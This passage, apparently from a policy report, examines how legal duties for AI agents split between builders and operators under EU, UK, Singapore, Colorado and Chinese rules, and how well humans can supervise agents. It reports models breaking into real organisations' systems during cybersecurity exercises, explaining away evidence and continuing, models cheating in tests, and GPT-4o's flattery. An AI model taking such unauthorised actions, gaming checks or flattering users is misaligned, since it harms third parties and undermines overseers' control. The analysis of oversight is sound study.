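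The builder can also replace the model in an agent that is already running, often with a better one. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. But in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had done well in OpenAI's own measurements and in trials with users. After a similar update, the invoice agent might accept an excuse for a new bank account that it would have questioned the day before.

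The builder and the operator may both be unable to predict how an update and a configuration will combine. Suppose an operator sets up the nine-agent team on Sonnet 4.6, finds that it performs about as well as a single agent, and keeps it. If the builder then switches the team to the more capable Mythos Preview, the gap between the team and a single agent could grow from about 1 point to 59. The operator's setup was sound for the old model, and the builder could have thoroughly tested the new model on its own without seeing a problem.

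### Anthropic's models on the open internet

In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Irregular, a partner company, had built the exercises. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

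Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic changed its mind six weeks later, after rerunning the models from points partway through the exercises and altering the evidence they saw.

Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but almost never checked whether it had permission to attack. It was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A third model had stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic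 now blames two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about harm.

Suppose that Anthropic had only made the models and another company had run the exercises. If responsibility were divided, that company would be responsible for the open connection, the false statement that there wasn't one, and the missing list of permitted systems, because all three are matters of configuration. It would also be responsible for failing to notice what was happening during runs of 10 to 34 hours. The model maker would be responsible for the models' habit of explaining away evidence, which nobody had put in the instructions. Responsibility for the missing safeguards would depend on who removed them, and an operator that asked for a model without safeguards would be responsible for containing it.

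Anthropic made the models, wrote the instructions and switched off the safeguards, so it was the builder and also filled most of the operator's role. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) divides the causes in much the same way, into a failure of operational security and two problems with how the models behaved.

Misconfigured tests can't be the whole explanation for agents' unsanctioned actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) is partly right to put more of the blame on the companies that build and run such tests than on the models, since Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But in a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people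 and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by telling its agent that the accounts are dummies for practice while leaving it connected to the real bank. If the bank's replies made it obvious that the money was real and the agent kept paying, the wholesaler would have broken its operating duties and the builder would have broken its behaviour duty. Either of them could have prevented the loss. The wholesaler would find it hard to prove the builder's part, though, because it couldn't rerun the model or examine its internal workings as Anthropic did, and even Anthropic got its first diagnosis wrong.

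### When the law treats an operator as the builder

Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out three ways an operator can take over the duties of a provider, the Act's rough equivalent of a builder. All three concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The main duties for such systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

An operator becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the two companies may divide the duties differently by contract. The test doesn't depend on who shaped the system's behaviour, so a recruitment agency that puts its logo on another company's screening agent becomes the provider even if it changes none of the code. The rule makes sense for the public, who can see whose logo is on the system but not who built it.

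An operator also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. A modification is substantial if the builder didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's safety requirements or changes the purpose the builder assessed. Suppose a screening agent ranks applicants for a recruiter to review, and the operator lets it send rejections by itself. If the builder assessed only the ranking, the operator has probably become the provider, because nobody now checks the agent's decisions. If the assessment also covered automatic rejections, the operator has not become the provider.

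The remaining test applies when someone makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. The wholesaler's invoice agent is not high-risk, but if a manager tells it to read CVs and rank the applicants, that instruction can turn the wholesaler into a provider. Raising the payment threshold from €50,000 to €5 million would not, although it could do the wholesaler far more damage. The intended purpose includes what the builder claims in its sales material, so a builder can't easily advertise an agent for recruitment and then rely on a manual that forbids that use.

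Once an operator becomes the provider, the original builder no longer counts as the provider of that particular system. The builder must still cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One line in the builder's terms could therefore leave the operator with a provider's duties and few of the documents it needs to meet them. This is hard on a small company that didn't read the terms, but the alternative is to make builders support uses they have forbidden.

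The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a different test for modified general-purpose models. As a rule, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the threshold would be roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. A wholesaler that fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of old invoices would use about one 500,000th of the threshold amount.

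An advantage of this kind of threshold is that a company can check whether it has crossed it. But Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo a model's safeguards, so computing power is a poor measure of how far someone has changed a model's behaviour. An operator could make a model much more dangerous without coming near the threshold.

Article 25 has a related weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act depends on being able to draw a boundary around a system at deployment, and on its risks staying fairly stable afterwards. The tests for modification concern changes that somebody made, so they are much harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour has drifted over months of conversations with suppliers.

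### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The publisher can't update or withdraw those copies, and it may not know who has them. An operator with its own copy won't get unexpected updates, but it won't get automatic fixes either. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. If one of their makers publishes a version that cheats less, existing copies will keep cheating at the old rate until their owners replace them.

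The publisher can reasonably be held responsible for the model as released and for the accuracy of its claims about testing. It makes little sense to require the publisher to keep every copy up to standard, as Britain requires an authorised self-driving entity to do for its vehicles. That duty should fall on whoever builds an agent around the copy and offers it to customers, because that company can switch to another model. If the wholesaler downloads a model and builds its own invoice agent, it has almost nobody to share the responsibility with.

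Publishers may object that being held responsible even for the original release would discourage them from giving models away. The AI Act partly addresses this concern by exempting many free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption is easier to defend for a researcher who publishes a small model than for a large company that publishes a powerful one to win customers for its cloud service.

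### Making changes easier to trace

Builders could state operating limits that cover an agent's configuration as well as its tasks. The invoice agent's builder might promise that the agent is fit for payments below €10,000 to suppliers already on file, using its standard instructions and no extra tools. But a builder can't test situations it hasn't thought of. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A builder might also protect itself by setting limits so narrow that every real customer exceeds them.

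Version locking would let an operator keep the same model until it has tested the next one. Model makers already offer dated versions that stay fixed until retirement. But a locked version keeps its faults. An operator that had stayed on Claude Opus 5 to avoid surprises would have missed the large fall in cheating that came with Opus 5.5. Operators could have a few weeks to test ordinary updates while urgent security fixes go through immediately. The builder would then have to decide which updates are urgent, and might find that most are.

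Builders could instead give notice of changes, but they can only describe the effects they have discovered. OpenAI's notice of its GPT-4o update could not have warned of the flattery, because OpenAI's own measurements had missed it. Many small operators also couldn't work out what a technical notice means for them. The builder would help more by letting the wholesaler compare the old and new versions on 200 past invoices, including a few forgeries, before the switch.

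If the cause of a harm is still unclear, a court could presume that whoever made the last change was responsible unless they prove otherwise. This would give both sides a reason to test and record their changes. The objection is that the last change is often irrelevant. The wholesaler updates its supplier list every day, so it would nearly always have made the last change. Builders might also put off fixing faults, because each fix would make them presumed responsible for whatever went wrong next.

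A narrower presumption would avoid much of this. It could apply only to significant changes that the other side had no chance to test, such as a new model the builder installed overnight without notice. It would also count against the wholesaler if the wholesaler had connected the agent to a new payment system outside the stated limits without telling the builder.

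## What regulators now require of builders and operators of AI agents

A presumption about untested changes would help only after someone had lost money. Regulators can also tell builders and operators in advance what they must do. The European Union and Colorado do this through binding laws on AI, while British regulators apply existing consumer, data and financial rules. Singapore has voluntary guidance written specifically for agents.

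Under the binding rules, a company's duties depend mainly on what an agent is for and whom it affects, and much less on how freely it acts. As a result, hardly any of these rules apply to the wholesaler's invoice agent.

### When the EU treats an agent as high-risk

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent can be high-risk only if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act. These areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

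Some systems in those areas are exempt because they pose little risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that sorts job applications by vacancy would probably be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means evaluating them by automatically processing their personal data.

Paying invoices isn't in Annex III. The Act is meant to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, and a business can protect its own money with contracts and internal controls.

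General-purpose office agents are harder to classify, because one customer may use the product to book meeting rooms and another to screen job applicants. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A builder that never intended its agent for recruitment may avoid the high-risk duties, and an operator that uses the agent for recruitment may then take on those duties under Article 25.

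### The new dates

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to a list of new dates from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI embedded in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The law that changed the dates, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and came into force three days later. Many web pages still give the old start date of 2 August 2026.

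A system put on the market before these duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Agents may soon lose this exemption because builders update them so often. Someone will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, because two models can behave very differently under the same instructions.

AKOS notes that the postponement doesn't cover the transparency duty on providers of systems that interact directly with people. These providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the invoice agent emails a supplier's staff to query a bill, its builder already has this duty.

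### What the builder designs and the operator does

Suppose the wholesaler buys a second agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects the weakest. This agent is high-risk, so from December 2027 the Act would divide the duties much as this reference does. The builder would have to manage the risks, test the agent, and make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose.

Article 14 also requires the builder to design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The recruiters must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its rankings and overrule them. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state. The builder has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

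The builder can build these measures into the product or specify them for the operator to carry out. For example, it could make the agent hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, or write in the manual that a recruiter should check rejections each evening. The second option is cheaper for the builder, but more can go wrong. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't explicitly require trials with ordinary recruiters on an ordinary working day. A builder could therefore repeat Boeing's mistake of counting on people to react in ways that nobody has properly tested.

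Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. The wholesaler must follow the builder's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement should prevent the wholesaler from blaming a recruiter who had no power to stop the agent. The wholesaler must also tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell applicants when it uses one to help make decisions about them. If it controls the agent's input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the agent's purpose.

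The wholesaler must then monitor the agent and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the builder hosts the agent and holds the logs, the builder has a similar duty. If the wholesaler has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the builder and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents.

The Act requires the operator to monitor the agent according to the builder's instructions. If the manual recommends checking 20 rankings a week, a wholesaler that checks 20 has a good argument that it has done its duty, even if 20 is far too few to reveal a bias against older applicants. The builder is therefore partly responsible for how well the operator supervises. The builder must also keep monitoring the agent's performance after the sale.

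British law requires a self-driving car to be safe without anyone watching it, whereas the AI Act counts human oversight among the measures that make a high-risk system safe enough. The recruitment agent's builder may therefore rely on the recruiters to some extent, so it matters much more that they can do what the builder expects of them.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. Article 14 relies on a person being able to follow what a system is doing while it runs and stop it before the damage is done. A doctor can plausibly do this with software that gives one recommendation at a time. But the recruitment agent might search several databases, exchange messages with applicants and send 300 rejections in the time it takes a recruiter to read one CV. The recruiter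 could stop the agent, but might have no reason to until the rejections had gone out.

Baum and colleagues offer the best reply, proposing that much of the oversight should happen before the agent acts. The person in charge sets the rules, limits and values that the agent works within, and the conditions for referring a case to a human. Afterwards, that person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and improves the rules. They argue that this is still human oversight during use, and arguably in line with Article 14.

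The idea comes from research on how people supervise automated machinery. A supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring gets harder, and planning and learning matter more. Managers already delegate to staff in much the same way. But employees pick up a firm's expectations through training and conversation, while an agent needs them written down.

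The rules might allow the recruitment agent to reject an applicant only for lacking a licence the job requires. It would have to refer applicants to a recruiter if they mentioned a disability, and stop altogether if it rejected more than 60% of a day's applicants. A recruiter would read a sample of the rejections each week. This seems more realistic oversight than asking someone to watch 300 rejections as they happen.

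The reply has limits. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee and interrupt the agent while it is in use, so good rules written in advance aren't enough. Baum and colleagues accept this and describe advance rules as a complement to intervention. The conditions for referral also have to work when the agent is wrong. An instruction to refer suspicious invoices would not have saved the wholesaler, because its agent didn't classify the forgery as suspicious. A rule in the payment software that blocked any payment to a new bank account would have worked however the agent classified the invoice. Advance oversight is therefore most convincing where something other than the model enforces the rules.

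Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent's rules is morally answerable for its failures even without fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A failure seems to be the operator's if its rules leave out something important or nobody reads the logs, and the builder's if the agent ignores a clear rule. When a sensible rule becomes a faulty software setting, responsibility depends on who made the setting.

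This approach could give operators more work than they can do. A small wholesaler doesn't know which rules a recruitment agent needs, but the builder does, or at least should. Article 14 gives regulators a basis for expecting the builder to supply sensible rules with the product.

### The model maker's duties in the EU

Since August 2025 the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack, which get relatively little attention in the Act itself.

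For an ordinary business agent, the model maker has to document its model and perhaps manage systemic risks. The agent builder has few duties under the Act, even though it connected the model to the bank account, and the wholesaler has almost none. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that passing documents down the chain is enough, because agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the firms involved.

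Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the recent amendments gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. With some exceptions, the office will supervise systems whose builder also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise the rest. Two nearly identical recruitment agents could have different regulators if one builder trained its own model and the other used another company's. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. Having one regulator for both model and product does at least make it harder for a company to blame one for a fault in the other.

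### Singapore's tasks for each party

IMDA's framework is more specific about agents than the AI Act is. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare users to take some responsibility.

Much of the framework divides tasks within the organisation that deploys the agent. Senior managers decide what the agent is for and which uses to allow. The product team designs, tests and monitors it, while the security team sets basic protections and tries to break them. Staff who use the agent must follow the company's policies. The organisation also gives each agent its own identity and links it to a responsible person or department, so that someone can find out whose agent made a payment.

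IMDA says organisations should choose checkpoints that need human approval, especially before irreversible or high-stakes actions, rather than have people approve everything. They should also check from time to time that the approvals still work. Those checks could catch people approving actions out of habit, much as doctors can fall into dismissing drug alerts.

Users have to know what the agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work closely with an agent also need training, partly so that they keep the skills to notice its mistakes. An afternoon looking at forged invoices would help the wholesaler's clerk more than a general course on AI.

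The framework fits a bank that builds its own agents better than the wholesaler, which has no product team and bought a finished product. Much of the product team's work therefore falls to the model maker and the agent builder, so the contract has to specify who does what. There is no separate penalty for ignoring the framework, but Singapore's ordinary laws still apply.

### Britain's general rules

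British law has nothing like Articles 14 and 26 for agents in general. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the competition and consumer regulator, makes a business as responsible for its agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

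Britain therefore makes a company that uses an agent responsible for what the agent does as well as for supervising it. If a shop's refund agent keeps telling customers that they can't return faulty goods, the shop has broken the law even if the error comes from the model. The customer doesn't have to find out who made the model, and the shop has a strong reason to question its supplier before buying.

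The CMA expects the business to test the agent, check its performance regularly and act quickly on problems, for example by changing its instructions or workflow. If the agent came from another company, the business has to check that the supplier trained it properly. A shop can do most of this, but it can't retrain the model. If better instructions don't stop the false answers, the shop may have to turn the agent off and go back to human staff.

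The guidance is less clear about how closely someone has to watch the agent. It calls for a human in the loop who is "actively checking" that the agent's decisions are correct, but its examples describe regular reviews by someone with suitable experience. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day could manage regular reviews, but it would have little reason to use the agent if someone had to check every refund.

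The same law has a different effect when a company sells an agent directly to the public. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said suppliers of such products will always know far more about them than their customers do. It said suppliers must understand the risks and act on them, and give customers easy control over what an agent can access and how independently it works. The terms must not surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the regulator.

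The CMA advises people to check their agent's settings regularly, but they have no legal duty to do so. A consumer who lets Muse run unattended is in some ways its operator, yet most of the legal duties stay with Meta. The wholesaler doesn't get this protection when it buys a business product, although it may understand the product no better than a consumer does.

The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) have coordinated their positions through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), concerns how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a letter of 16 November, the DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that launch such products.

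The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reached outside systems, but has not found any of them in breach. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO's Richard Nevinson had already said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO is also collecting evidence for a statutory code, which could eventually give model makers and operators more specific duties.

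Financial rules may apply to agent builders too. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges loans, payments or investments for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A regulator could then inspect the builder before customers lost money.

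Even if existing law applies, that doesn't establish which firm caused a problem. The DRCF has acknowledged that autonomy and interactions between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility", in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Under the CMA's approach, the customer doesn't have to work out which firm was at fault, because the business is responsible whether it or its supplier caused the problem. The business still has to settle responsibility with its supplier.

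### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It also required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess their systems' effects. The legislature postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

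The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. If the wholesaler used its agents in Colorado, the law would cover the recruitment agent but not the invoice agent.

A developer must give deployers documents on the technology's intended uses, training data and known limitations, with instructions for using it and for human review. It must also tell them about material updates. The deployer must tell people that it is using the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what role the technology played, and must let the person correct wrong personal data. The person can also ask for a meaningful human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

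The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care. The builder of a recruitment agent could comply by accurately describing the agent's weaknesses, without fixing them, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The law doesn't require the operator to look for mistakes either. Human review starts only when a rejected applicant asks for it, so applicants do much of the supervision. They may do it badly, because someone who knows only about their own rejection can't tell whether the agent has rejected nearly everyone over 50.

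The change has some merit. "Reasonable care" was vague, and small businesses would have struggled to assess the effects of software they hadn't built. A right to have a person reconsider a decision is concrete and fairly easy to enforce. But it works only for decisions that someone can reverse, so it would be little use to a supplier whose payment had gone to a fraudster.

### Federal and international guidance

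The United States has no general federal law that divides duties between the builders and operators of agents. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, started an initiative on voluntary standards for agents, covering subjects such as security and identity. Federal bank regulators told banks in 2023 guidance that relying on an outside firm doesn't reduce their own responsibility, so a bank is still responsible if a supplier's agent breaks banking rules.

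The most direct advice to operators comes from *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance by six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, this is the first multinational guidance on agents and dates from 1 May 2026.

The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until testing methods and standards improve, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and so should prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

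One of the guidance's examples resembles the wholesaler's case. A company lets an agent manage purchasing and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. As with the deleted file in Gray Swan's test, tighter permissions would have limited the damage.

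This advice is unusually practical because following it doesn't require predicting how an agent will behave. The wholesaler could lower its €50,000 limit immediately without understanding the model. But it would lose some of the time the agent saves, and the guidance has no penalties for competitors that ignore it to keep that advantage. Compare the Cloud reports that a policy group at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, found that neither the guidance nor the White House's March 2026 AI policy framework fully resolves who is accountable for agents.

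### China's policy on agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a policy document, called "implementation opinions", specifically on developing and using AI agents. It distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make by itself. Under it, users should know what an agent is doing and have the final say.

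Opinions of this kind guide officials and industry, but they don't normally create duties that a company can be fined for breaking. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, put most duties on the company that provides a service to the public. Those rules deal largely with content, data and security. They were written for systems that produce text and images, so they are little help in deciding whether a builder or an operator should have stopped a payment.

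The three-way distinction could be useful elsewhere. A builder could let the wholesaler pay known suppliers automatically, require the clerk's authorisation for a new bank account, and leave changes to the payment limit entirely to the finance director. Both sides would then know, before the agent started, which decisions needed a person.

### Where no one has the duty

The table below covers only the binding AI and consumer laws, not the guidance from Singapore, China and the cyber agencies. "Nobody" means these laws give the duty to neither side, although a contract or another law might. The British column covers businesses that use agents to deal with consumers, not personal agents such as Muse.

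The largest gap is in the EU column for other agents, which covers the invoice agent. The last row shows a gap in every column. If a supplier's sales agent and the wholesaler's purchasing agent keep raising each other's orders, each company may be supervising its own agent properly, but nobody is required to monitor how the two agents interact.

| Duty | EU: high-risk agents, from 2027 or 2028 | EU: other agents | UK: agents dealing with consumers | Colorado: important decisions about people, from 2027 |
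|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent behave safely and lawfully | Builder | Nobody | Operator | Nobody |
| Design the agent so that people can oversee it | Builder | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; the builder only supplies instructions |
| Supervise the agent in use | Operator, with some monitoring by the builder | Nobody | Operator | Nobody |
| Step in when something goes wrong | Operator | Nobody | Operator | Operator, if the person affected asks |
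| Tell people that AI is involved | Both | Builder, if the agent interacts with them | Operator, if it could affect their decisions | Operator |
| Watch how different companies' agents affect one another | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

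## How much of an agent's work an operator can watch

The number of staff an operator needs to supervise its agents depends on how many actions the agents take, how long a person needs to check one, and how often that person notices a mistake. In two recent experiments, people noticed fewer than half of the mistakes. Neither the EU AI Act nor the CMA's guidance sets out how many staff an operator needs.

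### Four kinds of supervision

An operator can have someone approve each action before it happens. The wholesaler's agent would prepare each payment and the clerk would release it. This way, a person always has a chance to prevent harm, but it saves the least work.

Watching live means following the agent's steps as it takes them and being ready to interrupt. This suits an agent that works on one valuable task at a time, such as moving a company's files to a new system, but nobody can follow 20 agents this way.

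An operator can review a sample of the agent's finished actions. This can reveal recurring faults and show roughly how often the agent goes wrong, but it happens too late to prevent mistakes in the actions reviewed, so it helps with those only if someone can reverse them.

With alarms, software checks every action and alerts a person only when something looks suspicious. Waymo's remote staff similarly respond when a car sends a help request. Alarms make the best use of people's time, but nobody sees the mistakes the software misses.

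| Kind of supervision | What the builder has to supply | What the operator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A pause before the action and a plain statement of what it will change | Someone who knows the work, may refuse, and is available whenever the agent runs |
| Watching live | A readable display of each step and a way to interrupt | One attentive person for each agent or small group |
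| Reviewing a sample | Complete logs that link each action to the documents behind it | Staff who could do the task themselves, with time set aside |
| Responding to alarms | Warnings, their rates of misses and false alarms, and a list of the agent's known failures | Someone who can respond quickly, and rules for what is suspicious in this business |

### The staffing sum

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents and each takes six consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a customer's record. That makes 1,200 actions an hour. If each review takes two minutes, one hour's actions take 40 hours to review, so 40 reviewers have to work at once. Doing this day and night would take about 170 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

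If the agents take 1,200 actions an hour, two reviewers are enough to check a random 5% of them, or 60 an hour. But if one action in 1,000 is wrong, the agents make about 20 errors every 17 hours, and the sample includes only one of them on average. The other 19 get through even if the reviewers catch every error in the sample.

The two reviewers would catch many more errors if they read the 60 riskiest actions each hour instead of a random 60. If those 60 contain half of all errors, the reviewers would see an error every 100 minutes. They should still check a few low-ranked actions at random, because otherwise they would never learn what the ranking misses. Ten such checks an hour would find an error only about once in eight days of continuous operation.

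The operator can also rank actions by how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the 1,200 actions an hour would be irreversible, and one person could check them all in 20 minutes. The share would probably be higher here, since the 1,200 leave out trivial steps such as opening a file. Even at 5%, two reviewers could check every irreversible action.

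Alarms need a low false-positive rate. Suppose the software flags 90% of errors and 1% of correct actions. It raises about 13 alarms an hour, of which one is real, and a reviewer can deal with them in 26 minutes. If it flags 5% of correct actions, it raises 61 alarms an hour, of which still about one is real. Staff would soon learn to dismiss them, as many doctors and pharmacists do with drug warnings.

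By contrast, if the wholesaler's agent makes 60 payments a day, the clerk could check them all in two hours. That is practical, but it would use up much of the time the agent saves, and the clerk would have to check payments before the money leaves rather than in the evening. A 5% sample would take six minutes a day. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the agent makes a wrong payment about every 17 working days, but the sample would include one only about every 16 months.

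Ranking helps the wholesaler most. If one payment in 30 goes to a new or changed bank account, the clerk has two to check each day. Calling both suppliers on numbers already on file might take 20 minutes and would have exposed the €40,000 forgery. The clerk would still miss a wrong amount paid to a genuine supplier, but the wholesaler has a better chance of getting that money back.

### How well people check

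These sums hold only if a reviewer notices every error, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people don't. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines, so Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that (*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, 1948).

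People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. A reviewer of the 200 agents would be looking for one error in 1,000.

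Operators are more likely to miss a machine's failures when it seems dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when its reliability stayed constant.

With automation bias, people also stop using evidence they already have. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a computer aid during a simulated flight. Those students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of them. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found a milder effect in medicine, where wrong computer advice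 made clinicians 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision than no advice.

Checking an agent's work seems to be at least as hard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). On the tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

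Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An operator choosing a reviewer for invoices should therefore value knowledge of invoices over knowledge of AI.

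Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research firm paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

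Anthropic's checking software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so having a person check commands as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the evidence on oversight for coming from artificial checking tasks, and both of these experiments used such tasks.

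If the two reviewers of the 200 agents notice 39% of the errors in the work they check, and they check a random 5% sample, they catch about one error every 42 hours. The agents make about 50 errors in that time. At the same detection rate, even 40 reviewers checking everything would miss about 17 of the 29 errors made each day.

### How people supervise a coding agent at work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

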